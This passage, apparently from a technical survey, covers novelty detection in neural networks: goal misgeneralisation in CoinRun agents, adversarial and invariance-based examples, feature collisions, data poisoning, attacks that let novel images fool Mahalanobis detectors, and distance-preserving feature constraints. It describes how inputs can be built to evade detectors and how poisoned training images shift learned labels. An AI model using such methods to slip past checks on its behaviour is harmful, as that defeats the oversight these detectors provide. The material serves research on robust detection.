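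If the conclusion is right, the failure resembles the case of the star on the striped mat. The agent's features would represent the terrain and the wall, which were enough to earn the reward in training, and moving the coin to an unusual place would not change those features.

### An objective that discards detail by design

PPO was not designed to remove the coin, but some objectives for training an agent's features do discard whatever doesn't affect rewards. One is based on bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to bisimilar states with the same probabilities. For states that are only roughly alike, a distance replaces this yes-or-no definition:

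$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big( \lvert R(s,a) - R(s',a)\rvert + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\, P(\cdot\mid s',a)\big) \Big).$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ is the distribution of the next state. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight, and $W_d$ is the average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. An engineer can train a feature map so that the distance between two states' features matches $d$.

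Two CoinRun levels that differ only in their background pattern are at distance zero, because the pattern affects neither the rewards nor the agent's movement. With an ideal feature map of this kind, the agent can play equally well in front of any background, but a density score can't detect a new background.

By this definition, the features should record the coin. A coin is worth 10 points, so two states are at least 10 apart if a step to the right collects a coin in one and earns nothing in the other. But the engineer can compute distances only for states in the training levels, where the coin is always beside the wall. A feature map that records the distance to the wall and ignores the coin can match these distances too, so training on them doesn't ensure that the features will register a coin elsewhere.

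### More varied levels and later tests of asking for help

Varying the coin's position in training can break the link between the coin and the wall, much as weighting does for birds and backgrounds. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels, and found that the larger the share, the less often the agents ignored the coin. The coin may not need to appear everywhere during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent learned to reach coins in any part of a level.

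This solution requires the engineer to notice the cue before deployment. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) describes another approach, in which an agent kept learning in the changed levels without receiving rewards there, and reports that the agent pursued the coin. This agent had unlabelled examples of the new situation, unlike an agent that meets a moved coin for the first time.

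Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the help-request experiments to 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. They compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert, some of which use novelty detectors, and measured performance over a range of penalties for each request. No method was consistently best, and all performed far worse than a strategy trained with access to the test environment and the expert.

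Engineers also have to choose a strategy before they have seen the new environment. Danesh and colleagues simulate this with a weaker agent trained on only a few tasks, and use the fully trained agent as the expert. They found this worked well for selecting strategies across their environments. It may be less suitable for detecting goal misgeneralisation, because a poorly trained agent may be visibly unsure of what to do, whereas the CoinRun agent runs confidently past the coin.

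## Inputs built to match familiar features

The tests described so far used novel inputs that researchers had collected, such as photographs of other classes or game levels with a moved coin. Researchers can also build novel inputs by searching for a picture that looks new to people but has the features or class scores of a familiar one.

### Two kinds of adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input built to make a network fail. In the usual kind, a change too small for people to notice alters the network's output. Jacobsen and colleagues define a second kind, in which a change that matters to people leaves the network's output or features unchanged.

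Let $D(x)$ be the network's label for an input and $o(x)$ the oracle's. A perturbation-based example $x^*$, built from $x$, satisfies

$$D(x^*) \neq D(x), \qquad D(x^*) \neq o(x^*),$$

and researchers usually also require the change to be smaller than some $\varepsilon$. An invariance-based example satisfies

$$G(x^*) = G(x), \qquad o(x^*) \neq o(x),$$

where $G$ can be the features at any layer, the logits or the label. It lies in the pre-image of $x$ but belongs to a different class.

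The network that sorts shapes by the mat beneath them may label a square "circle" if someone adds invisibly faint stripes to the plain mat under it. The altered picture is then a perturbation-based example. If someone instead replaces a circle on the striped mat with a square, the features and the label stay the same, so the new picture is an invariance-based example. A picture can be both if the faint stripes give the square exactly the features of a circle on the striped mat. It is then perturbation-based relative to the original picture of the square and invariance-based relative to the picture of the circle.

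A density score can't detect an invariance-based example that matches at the feature layer, because identical features get identical scores. It may well detect a perturbation-based example. Suppose a small change moves a square's features from (−5, 0) to (1, 0). The classifier now labels it "circle", but its squared Mahalanobis distance to the circle mean is 0.5·4² = 8, above the limit of 6, so the detector flags it.

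*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports this pattern for 14 trained networks. The changes altered each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels and were designed only to change the predicted label. Detecting changed images by their highest softmax probability gave an AUROC of 0.023, which means that the networks were almost always more confident about the changed images than the clean ones. The Mahalanobis score gave an AUROC of 0.88, but the experiment did not include changes designed to alter that score.

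### Recombining two images in an invertible network

Finding an input with given features usually takes a long search. Jacobsen and colleagues avoided the search by using an invertible network $F$, which turns each input into an output of the same length and can recover the input from that output. The first $C$ output numbers, one per class, are the logits $z_s$. The classifier ignores the remaining numbers, $z_n$.

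To build a new image, one takes the logits of image A and the unused numbers of image B, and runs the network backwards:

$$x_{\text{new}} = F^{-1}\big(z_s^A,\; z_n^B\big).$$

The new image has exactly the same logits as A, and therefore the same probability for every class.

Suppose a picture has two pixels, and the network computes the sum of their brightness and the difference, left minus right. The classifier uses only the sum. Picture A is (3, 1), with sum 4 and difference 2, and picture B is (0, 2), with sum 2 and difference −2. Combining A's sum with B's difference gives the picture (1, 3). The classifier gives it the same output as A, but it is brighter on the right, like B.

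Jacobsen and colleagues found that recombined ImageNet photographs looked close to natural, apart from occasional coloured artefacts, and that they looked like B. The 1,000 logits had almost no visible effect on what the picture showed. The natural appearance wasn't guaranteed, because recombined photographs would follow the distribution of real ones if the logits and the unused numbers were independent, which they generally aren't. The network was otherwise an ordinary classifier, with an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18.

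### Two spheres

No exact rule gives the correct label for a photograph, so the group also used an artificial task that has such a rule. Each input is a point in 100 dimensions on one of two spheres, with radii 1 and 10, and the network has to tell which sphere it is on. An invertible network trained on 500,000 points classified all 100,000 test points correctly.

The group then looked at flat slices through the space. The network's decision boundary was where it should be in a slice through two random data points. But in a slice through a data point and its recombined version, an input could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction.

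A classifier can be perfectly accurate on a dataset and still have such a blind direction. Suppose it computes a point's distance from the centre using only the first 99 coordinates, and answers "outer" if the result exceeds 5.5. It misclassifies a point on the outer sphere only if the last coordinate is beyond ±8.35, which practically never happens in a random sample because each coordinate there has a standard deviation of 1. But if a point on the inner sphere has a last coordinate of 0, changing that coordinate to √99 ≈ 9.95 moves the point to the outer sphere, and the classifier still computes a distance of 1 and answers "inner". Jacobsen and colleagues tested a rule of this kind, which classified the original data perfectly but fell to chance after they shifted the ignored coordinate.

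They conclude that the failure in the sphere test did not come from a lack of training data. More data from the same source would be unlikely to help the 99-coordinate rule, because a value of 9.95 lies almost ten standard deviations from the mean, but training data that included such points would help.

### An ordinary network

ResNet-152 cannot be run backwards to produce an image from its logits, so the researchers started with one photograph and gradually changed it until its logits nearly matched those of another. They did not limit the size of the change, but each result still looked like the photograph it started from.

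It is less clear that invariance explains this result. Each finished image is also an ordinary adversarial example relative to its starting photograph, because a change that people barely notice moved the logits a long way. ResNet-152 may have been too sensitive to that change rather than insensitive to something important. The evidence for both networks also consists of sample images, without a success rate or labels from independent viewers.

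### Equal class scores with different features

Two images with the same logits can have different features. ResNet-152 computes its 1,000 logits from 2,048 features with a linear map, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any logit. For example, an output layer that uses only the first shape feature gives the gigantic circle at (5, 5) the same logits as an average red circle at (5, 0), but the Mahalanobis score flags the gigantic one. Matching logits therefore doesn't prove that a density score at the layer before the output would fail.

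The invertible network also retained the missing information. Jacobsen and colleagues trained another classifier on the unused numbers of a network for handwritten digits. It misclassified 0.34% of the test digits, compared with 0.39% for the logits. A recombined digit has exactly B's unused numbers, so this second classifier gives it the same label as B, while the logits give it the same label as A. If A and B show different digits, the two labels almost always disagree, and an engineer who compared them would notice. Jacobsen and colleagues instead introduced a loss that penalises class information in the unused numbers.

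### Matching the features themselves

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, matched an earlier layer directly. They took a source image $I_s$ and a guide image $I_g$, and looked for an image that stays close to the source but has nearly the guide's features:

$$\min_I \lVert \phi(I) - \phi(I_g)\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert I - I_s\rVert_\infty < \delta.$$

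The condition limits the change in every pixel to $\delta$, usually 10 of 255 brightness levels. In a late layer of Caffenet, an early ImageNet network, the distance to the guide's 4,096 features fell to 12% of its original value on average. In a test of 100 random pairs, 95 of the finished images got the guide's label and none kept the source's. People still saw the source and no trace of the guide.

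The group tested whether the finished images were statistical inliers, because a small distance alone doesn't show that the features look ordinary. They first compared each built image's three nearest neighbours among the training images with those of its guide. All three matched in 71 of 100 cases, and at least two matched in 95.

Next, they fitted a Gaussian to 15 training images close to the guide in feature space and centred it on the guide. They compared the built image's probability under this Gaussian with those of other neighbours of the guide, and found that the Gaussian described the built images well. They also compared the directions from the built image to nearby training images with the directions from the guide to the same images. The members of a cluster all lie in roughly the same direction from a point far outside it, but on all sides of a point inside it. The built images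 were inliers by this measure too.

Adversarial images made only to change the predicted label did not look like inliers. They were not close to their nearest neighbours, and a Gaussian fitted around the nearest neighbour described them poorly. This agrees with the later finding that a Mahalanobis score detects many such images.

If the guide is a training image, a nearest-neighbour score with $k = 1$ would presumably rate its imitation as highly familiar, because the imitation and the guide were much closer together than a training image and its nearest neighbour in the same class usually are. The result for a Mahalanobis score is harder to predict. The Gaussian test was fitted to 15 points, so it could estimate the variance in at most 14 directions, and it treated the remaining directions of the 4,096-dimensional space alike. It would barely register a small deviation in a direction where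 familiar features hardly vary, whereas a Mahalanobis score would magnify it.

### What random networks reveal about the cause

Sabour and colleagues repeated the search on untrained networks with random weights. With one type of random weights, the distance to the guide's features again fell to 12%, and with another it fell to 26%. Feature collisions, pairs of different-looking images with nearly the same features, can therefore occur in a network that has not learned to ignore anything.

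Part of the reason is that Caffenet's input has far more dimensions (154,587) than the layer in question (4,096). A typical image can therefore be changed very slightly in at least 150,491 independent directions with practically no effect on the features. Training influences which directions these are, but any network that compresses its input this much must have them.

The count doesn't explain why such a small change to the source was enough to reach the guide's features. The features must also be very sensitive to changes in some input directions. Sabour and colleagues tested whether a linear approximation of the network around the source could explain this, but under that approximation the distance to the guide's features stayed above 80% of its original value.

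The search also failed in some cases. For handwritten digits and other low-resolution images, the group sometimes had to allow changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. The search often failed at the same layer of a Caffenet fine-tuned on photographic styles. This suggests that narrow training doesn't always make collisions easier to find, though the group offers only tentative explanations.

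### Collisions in training data and metamers

Attackers can use feature collisions in data poisoning, which means adding examples to a training set to change what the network learns. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues described such a method in *Poison Frogs!* (2018). The planted image looks like its own class and has the correct label, so a person who checks the data sees nothing wrong, but its features are close to those of a target image from another class. A classifier that learns the planted image's label may then give the target the same label.

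A planted image could also make a novel target look familiar. It adds a training point next to the target in feature space, so a nearest-neighbour score with $k = 1$ finds a close match. With $k = 50$, a single planted image makes almost no difference. Further training may change the feature map and move the two images apart.

Other researchers build collisions to find out which differences between inputs do not affect a network's response. Metamers are physically different stimuli that look or sound the same to a person, such as two mixtures of light with the same apparent colour. A model metamer is an input that produces the same response as a natural one at some stage of a network. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated such images and sounds for many networks and asked people to identify them. People often could not recognise metamers generated to match a late stage, although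 the network responded to them as it did to the natural originals.

Other networks often failed to recognise these inputs too. So a network's insensitivity to some differences is specific to that network, and another network may respond to them.

### Small changes aimed at a novelty score

Someone can make a novel image pass as familiar by changing it in whatever way improves its score, without imitating a particular guide. Fort (2022) tested this in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, using a large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. On unaltered images, the model's Mahalanobis score separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.980, better than the human benchmark of about 0.96.

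Fort then changed each pixel of the novel images by at most 1 of 255 brightness levels. The network takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, so Fort enlarged the CIFAR photographs from 32 by 32. The table compares changes to the enlarged copies with changes to the originals.

| Score | Novel images | Unchanged | Enlarged copy changed | Small original changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.413 | 0.931 |
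| Relative Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 0.971 | 0.718 | 0.901 |
| Highest softmax probability | CIFAR-10 | 0.943 | 0.275 | – |
| Mahalanobis | House numbers | 0.994 | 0.345 | – |
| Relative Mahalanobis | House numbers | 0.972 | 0.432 | – |

Changing the enlarged copy pushed four of the five results below chance. House numbers, the far-distribution set, were no safer than CIFAR-10.

Someone who could alter only the original photograph, which has 3,072 adjustable values instead of the enlarged copy's 442,368, would have done much less damage with changes of this size. Averaging the scores of two networks also reduced the damage. For the relative score, AUROC after the change was 0.786 for the pair, compared with 0.698 and 0.685 for the networks separately.

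The figures may still be too favourable to the detectors. Fort used a simple search with an arbitrarily chosen step size, and a better search could lower the AUROC further. Part of the relative score's advantage may come from being harder to attack with this particular search.

These images pass as familiar because tiny changes to the input changed the transformer's features a great deal, whereas the blue circle passed because the network ignored a difference.

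### Later attempts at more stable scores

Later work has reduced the effect of small changes to an input but not removed it. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) proposes ROSS, a method that scores 25 randomly noised copies of an input and takes the median. If the median is high enough to suggest a familiar input, ROSS raises it further when the 25 scores agree closely, because a novel input's score is expected to change more under noise than a familiar one's.

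The group applied ROSS to four existing scores, three based on the logits or probabilities and one on the distance to the decision boundaries. With changes of up to 8 brightness levels, the AUROC of the softmax score for a CIFAR-10 network was 0.038, and ROSS raised it to 0.527. The best of the four versions reached 0.588. For a CIFAR-100 network, no version exceeded 0.45. The group built the changes against the underlying score rather than ROSS, so ROSS probably looks better here than it would against changes designed for it.

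A detector that catches some constructed inputs can miss others built to evade it. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that a Mahalanobis detector caught every example of one type, but none once the search for examples also targeted the detector. *HALO* (2025), which proposes a training method for more robust detectors, calls the task on CIFAR-100 "still far from solved".

### How robustness can increase invariance

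The usual defence against small changes is to train a network to keep its label under every change up to a size $\varepsilon$. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can make the network ignore changes that matter.

Suppose changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, while changing 25 others only adds specks. A network that keeps its label under any 20 changes must label the new 5 as a 3. If it is robust to only 19 changes, the specks may still change its label. No limit $\varepsilon$ on the number of changed pixels solves both problems, because that number doesn't measure how much the meaning has changed.

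A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but constructing one is as hard as the original classification task. The measure would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Anyone who had it could then classify every image correctly by finding its nearest labelled example.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST digits. They tried to turn one digit into another by changing the brightness of each pixel by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. This can raise a black pixel to 0.4 and lower a white one to 0.6, which leaves little contrast. Forty people then labeled the results, and an image counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. An automatic method succeeded for 37% of its 100 images, and one of the researchers succeeded for 88% of the images he edited by hand.

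One of the tested networks came with a mathematical proof that it would keep the original, correct label for 87% of test digits under any change of this size. The proof was right, but it assumed that the original label remained correct. On the 100 automatically generated images, the network matched the original label 96% of the time and the label people gave only 63%. On the 50 images made by hand, it matched the label people gave 12% of the time.

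When people labelled an automatically generated image differently from the original, an undefended network agreed with the new label 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for five networks with various defences. All six networks classified 99% of ordinary digits correctly. In a separate series of networks, training for robustness to larger changes reduced agreement with people.

Accuracy on ordinary images doesn't drop, because MNIST contains hardly any images like the constructed ones. Its digits are centred and nearly black and white, so crude properties predict the label better than they would for digits in general. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and it remains one after changes of 0.4 per pixel. Tramèr and colleagues found that training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the problem, but the networks trained to resist large changes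 still did worse than the undefended network.

These results concern the network's labels and don't carry over to its features. Tramèr and colleagues point out that, in 2019, Engstrom and colleagues found it hard to build two images with different meanings but nearly the same representation in a robust network. Feather and colleagues likewise found that people recognised metamers more easily if the network had been trained to resist small changes. This is probably because such training limits how far a small change to an image can move its features, which makes it harder to disguise one image as another. The same training could make labels too invariant and still remove many of the feature collisions that would fool a density score.

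### How often such inputs occur

One objection is that nobody encounters these images outside a laboratory. To make a recombined photograph or a feature collision, an optimiser sets thousands of pixel values together in a combination that would almost never arise by chance. If $B$ is the set of inputs that a detector wrongly accepts and $Q$ is the distribution of novel inputs that an agent encounters, the agent misses a fraction $Q(B)$ of them. A constructed input proves that $B$ is not empty, but $Q(B)$ could still be tiny.

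The objection is weaker for simple invariances such as the shape sorter's. Nobody needs to search for a blue circle, and how often the robot misses blue pieces depends only on how often they arrive. The sphere classifier that ignores the last coordinate is safe as long as that coordinate stays near zero, but a faulty sensor could shift it for every input.

Novel photographs can also pass as familiar in large numbers without an attacker modifying them. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tests detectors on novel images found within ImageNet-1K's validation set. Even for the network on which detection worked best, the best detection score had an FPR@95 of 64.4%. For ResNet-50, the lowest FPR@95 was 80.2%. The benchmark selects difficult images, so it doesn't give the miss rate for a particular agent either.

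An engineer can estimate that rate only from novel inputs like those the agent will meet. If a detector flags all of 300 such inputs drawn at random, the engineer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%, because a detector that missed 1% would flag all 300 only about 5% of the time. The estimate no longer applies if the agent moves to a new setting or if someone starts choosing inputs to get past the detector.

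## Forcing features to keep distances or information

Since 2020, researchers have tried to make detectors miss fewer novel inputs by improving the feature map, so that training can't discard all the information that isn't needed to predict the labels. Some methods tie the distances between features to the distances between inputs. Others require the features to contain enough information to rebuild the input, or use networks that cannot lose any information.

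### What the two bounds require

The bi-Lipschitz constraint is the inequality

$$K_L\, d_I(x_1,x_2) \;\le\; d_F\big(\phi(x_1),\phi(x_2)\big) \;\le\; K_U\, d_I(x_1,x_2),$$

where $d_I$ is the distance between two inputs, $d_F$ the distance between their features, and $K_L$ and $K_U$ are positive constants. Mukhoti and colleagues state it for all pairs of inputs. The lower bound rules out feature collapse, because two different inputs must have features at least $K_L$ times as far apart as the inputs themselves. The upper bound prevents a tiny change to an image from moving its features a long way.

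Suppose every shape in the shape sorter's pictures covers 100 pixels on a white background, with colour values from 0 to 1. Red is (1, 0, 0), blue is (0, 0, 1) and white is (1, 1, 1), so any two of these colours are √2 apart. The training pictures contain only red and white, so a picture of a blue circle differs from each of them in at least 100 pixels and is at least √200 ≈ 14.1 away. With $K_L = 0.5$, its features must be at least 0.5 × 14.1 ≈ 7.1 away from those of every training picture, so the feature map can no longer give the blue circle the same features as an otherwise identical red one.

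### The gradient penalty in DUQ

DUQ compares an input's features with one centroid per class and trains the resulting values $K_c$ to be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_c \big[\, y_c \log K_c + (1-y_c)\log(1-K_c) \,\big],$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class. Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, point out that this loss is prone to feature collapse on its own. DUQ therefore adds a two-sided gradient penalty, which has the general form

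$$\lambda\,\big(\lVert \nabla_x h(x)\rVert_2 - 1\big)^2.$$

Here $h(x)$ is a number computed from the network's output, and its gradient measures how strongly $h(x)$ responds to small changes in the input. The penalty rises if this response is stronger or weaker than the target, set to 1.

A gradient of the right length doesn't guarantee a response in every direction. If $h(x) = x_1$, the gradient has length 1 everywhere, although $h$ doesn't depend on $x_2$. A network could satisfy such a penalty by responding to outlines without responding to colour. The penalty is also only a soft constraint, whose effect depends on $\lambda$, and it is slow to compute because training has to differentiate the gradient itself. DUQ failed to converge on CIFAR-100 in experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues and in those by Postels and colleagues. Postels and colleagues attribute the failure to the centroids,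 which become noisy with 100 classes and only 600 images for each.

### Spectral normalisation with residual connections

Liu and colleagues chose a faster method for SNGP (2020), a network with a Gaussian process as its output layer. Van Amersfoort and colleagues adopted the same method for DUE, their version of deep kernel learning. The method combines two parts, one for each bound.

Spectral normalisation provides the upper bound. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and the method rescales the weights to keep this factor below a chosen limit. On its own, this doesn't provide the lower bound. If a layer multiplies the outline by 3 and the colour by 0.1, dividing its weights by 3 gives factors of 1 and 0.033, which weakens the response to colour further.

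The lower bound comes from residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, so that the block computes $x + g(x)$. If $g$ stretches distances by a factor of at most $c < 1$, it can cancel only part of the difference between two inputs:

$$(1-c)\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert \;\le\; \lVert x_1+g(x_1)-x_2-g(x_2)\rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert.$$

The bounds multiply from block to block. With 12 blocks and $c = 0.5$, the lower factor is 0.5¹² ≈ 0.00024 and the upper one is 1.5¹² ≈ 130. The blue circle's guaranteed distance from the training features would be about 0.003, though its actual distance may be far larger.

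If $c$ is 1 or more, there is no guarantee, since $g(x) = -x$ would cancel the input. Mukhoti and colleagues set the limit for each layer to 3 in one of their experiments because that value worked best in cross-validation. They cite an analysis by Smith and colleagues (2021) that supports a link between spectral normalisation and the bi-Lipschitz property, but the simple argument above gives no lower bound for a limit of 3.

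Other parts of the network can break the bounds too. Batch normalisation rescales each channel of a layer by its spread in the data, and van Amersfoort and colleagues found that in trained ResNets it stretched some channels by a factor of up to about 12. DUE constrains these layers, but SNGP does not. A ResNet also shrinks the image at several stages, where the shortcut usually keeps only one pixel from every block of four. DDU's shortcut averages all four. DDU also replaces the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero, with a leaky version that multiplies them by 0.01.

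The constraint visibly helped in the two-blob experiment described earlier, where an ordinary network squeezed the plane almost to a line. A network with residual connections and spectral normalisation roughly kept the relative distances between points, and the marked point no longer landed on class data.

Well-spaced features help little if the output layer's uncertainty is low everywhere. SNGP approximates its Gaussian process with a linear model on a fixed number of random features. Once there is enough data to determine that model's weights precisely, its uncertainty becomes low even where there is no data. In a one-dimensional test by van Amersfoort and colleagues, SNGP's uncertainty in a gap in the data was high with 1,000 training points. With a million points, it was as low in the gap as among the data. DUE instead summarises the training set with a few learned reference points, and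 its uncertainty in the gap was similar at both sizes.

### DDU and its results

DDU leaves out the special output layer. The engineer trains an ordinary classifier with cross-entropy, residual connections and spectral normalisation. One more pass over the training data then gives the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of each class's features, along with the class's share $\pi_c$ of the training set. The score of a new input with features $z$ is the density

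$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c).$$

Unlike the Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues, DDU fits a separate covariance for each class.

Mukhoti and colleagues built a dataset called Dirty-MNIST to test whether DDU can tell novel inputs from ambiguous ones. Half of its images are ordinary handwritten digits, and the other half are blends of two digits that could reasonably have either label. The novel inputs were pictures of clothing. The entropy of the softmax probabilities, a measure of their spread, detected the clothing with an AUROC of only 0.83 to 0.84 in all three networks, because many ambiguous digits had equally uncertain predictions. Feature density had an AUROC of 0.714 in LeNet and 0.890 in VGG-16, which lack residual connections, and 0.999 in a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation.

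The densities of digits and clothing hardly overlapped in the ResNet, so the group concludes that its features had not collapsed. That is correct for these clothing images, but other new inputs could still have features similar to those of digits. The three networks also differ in their whole architecture, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint.

The group's CIFAR-10 experiments come closer to doing so. The table gives AUROC for a Wide-ResNet-28-10, averaged over 25 runs.

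| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| Feature density, no spectral normalisation | 0.961 | 0.909 | 0.906 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Five networks together (entropy) | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU beat the other single networks on all three test sets. On CIFAR-100, the near-distribution set, it gained about 2 points over softmax entropy. Feature density alone gave 1.6 of these points, and spectral normalisation added only 0.4. On house numbers, spectral normalisation accounted for about half of the gain.

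Spectral normalisation also made almost no difference to VGG-16, where feature density detected CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.866 without it and 0.864 with it. Mukhoti and colleagues suspect that residual connections matter more than the explicit limit on stretching. Spectral normalisation did help on one harder task, raising the AUROC on Tiny ImageNet from 0.781 to 0.831 for a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, although the result on house numbers didn't change.

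These results date from 2021, and networks pretrained on larger collections have done better on small photographs. For example, the large transformer in Fort's experiments separated CIFAR-10 from its CIFAR-100 training classes with an AUROC of 0.980. DDU was much weaker on large photographs. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it reached an AUROC of 0.594 on ImageNet-O, a collection of difficult images from other classes, compared with 0.507 for softmax entropy.

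### Does a stronger constraint work better?

If the constraint were responsible for good uncertainty estimates, strengthening it should improve them, at least up to a point. Postels and colleagues tested this by training small networks on handwritten digits and then rotating the digits in steps of 20 degrees. They measured how well each method's uncertainty ranked correct predictions above wrong ones.

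For DUQ, penalty strength had a correlation of −0.83 with this measure, so stronger penalties went with worse estimates. The correlations for DDU (−0.30) and SNGP (0.58) were weaker and had opposite signs. The group also concludes that the strength of these constraints is not strongly connected to how well the methods detect novel inputs. They suspect the distance measure is the cause, since straight-line distance between pixel values means little for images.

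Their other experiments show that high feature density is a poor sign that a prediction is correct. On CIFAR-10 images corrupted by, for instance, noise or blur, DDU's density separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.673, compared with 0.782 for softmax entropy and 0.833 for SNGP. On street scenes from a driving simulator with changing light and weather, DDU's AUROC fell to 0.467, slightly worse than chance. This AUROC compares correct with wrong predictions rather than familiar with novel inputs, so it doesn't measure feature collapse. It still matters for a robot that uses density to decide when to act alone, because the robot should do so only when its prediction is likely to be correct.

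Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, compared networks with no constraint, with residual connections only, and with the full bi-Lipschitz constraint. The constraint reduced collapse, but most of the reduction came from the residual connections, as Mukhoti and colleagues had suspected. The constraint improved detection on simple tasks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of tissue images from several hospitals.

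The constraint also made networks trained on plain digits worse at reading coloured ones, because it forced them to keep colour in their features. Colour had not varied in training, so the classifier had not learned to ignore it. Features that make a new colour detectable may therefore also make the classifier more likely to mislabel the input.

Zhang and colleagues propose dropping the constraint and using the angles between the features and a set of learned prototypes as new features. They report better detection than earlier single-network methods and describe the new features as distance-preserving. But their proof contains only an upper bound, which a network that maps every input to the same point would also satisfy. Angles also don't depend on length, so the feature vectors $z$ and $2z$ produce the same new features.

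### Asking the features to rebuild the input

A reconstruction loss avoids choosing a factor for distances. The engineer adds a decoder $\psi$, a second network that tries to rebuild the input from its features, and trains both with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\, \lVert x - \psi(\phi(x))\rVert_2^2.$$

Features that contain only the label would make the second term large, because the decoder couldn't know where the shape was or how big.

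In the rotated-digit experiment of Postels and colleagues, a method of this kind was the only one whose uncertainty estimates clearly improved as the constraint got stronger (a correlation of 0.76). Charpentier and colleagues found similarly small benefits on MNIST, but none on CIFAR-100. In their toy examples, features that did not help separate the classes could collapse completely, even with the reconstruction loss.

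The shape sorter suggests one way this can happen. The decoder needs each shape's outline, size and position, but not its colour, because it can paint every shape red. It can then reconstruct every training picture perfectly from features that contain no information about colour. Given a blue circle, the decoder would paint a red one. The loss only forces the features to keep what varies in the training data, and a domain feature is by definition the same in every training example.

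The features can also leave out properties that do vary, if those properties cover few pixels. Suppose half the training pictures have a grey mark of four pixels, and the network has too few features to record everything. Leaving out the mark adds much less to the squared error than misplacing a shape of 100 pixels, so the network will learn to record the shape's position first. If the mark identifies a different supplier, the owner may care more about the mark than the shape's position.

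### Distance in pixels is not distance in meaning

The bi-Lipschitz constraint did well on the blue circle because a change of colour affects many pixels. It can fail when a novel image is closer to the training images than a familiar test image is. Suppose the bounds are 0.5 and 1. If a novel image is 5 units from a training image, their features can be at most 5 apart. If a familiar test image is 12 units from its nearest training image, which belongs to the same class, its features must be at least 6 from those of any training image. A nearest-neighbour score based on plain distances with $k = 1$ will therefore rate the novel image as more familiar.

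Such distances are easy to find in the shape pictures. If a red circle moves far enough not to overlap its old position, 200 pixels change and the distance is √400 = 20. If a red star differs from a circle at the same position in only 20 pixels, the distance is √40 ≈ 6.3. The features of the two circles must then be at least 10 apart, while those of the star and the circle can be at most 6.3 apart. The constraint therefore makes a harmless shift change the features more than a new shape does.

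More training pictures would help here, because a circle at a new position would then usually have a close neighbour among them. This is much harder with photographs, since two pictures of the same dog breed can differ in almost every pixel.

Looser bounds give the network more freedom. If the lower factor were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the two classmates at a distance of 12 could be as little as 1.2 apart in features, and the novel image could still be 5 away from its neighbour. But the network could also place the novel image only 0.5 away. The bounds force the wrong order whenever the ratio of the two input distances exceeds $K_U/K_L$, but a larger $K_U/K_L$ allows more collapse. A score that rescales distances, such as the Mahalanobis score, can avoid the wrong order even with tight bounds, but only if the familiar variation and the novelty lie in different directions of the feature space.

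A distance measure that matched the images' meaning would avoid the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues argued earlier that constructing one is as hard as classifying the images.

### Fewer dimensions force some inputs together

Most feature maps produce fewer numbers than they receive. A CIFAR photograph consists of 3,072 colour values, and the Wide-ResNet turns it into 640 features. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, such a map must give some different inputs the same features.

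The simplest case is a circle on which temperature varies continuously. The difference in temperature between a point and its opposite changes sign when the point moves half a turn, because the two points have then swapped places. Since the difference changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere along the way, where the two opposite points have the same temperature. The theorem extends this to higher dimensions. Any continuous map from the surface of a ball in $n+1$ dimensions to $n$ numbers gives at least one pair of opposite points the same values.

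Neural networks of the kinds discussed here are continuous functions of their inputs. Among all changes of size $r$ to a photograph that combine 641 independent directions, at least one pair of opposite changes must therefore produce identical features, although the two resulting images are $2r$ apart. The lower bound would then require $K_L \cdot 2r \le 0$, which is impossible for a positive $K_L$.

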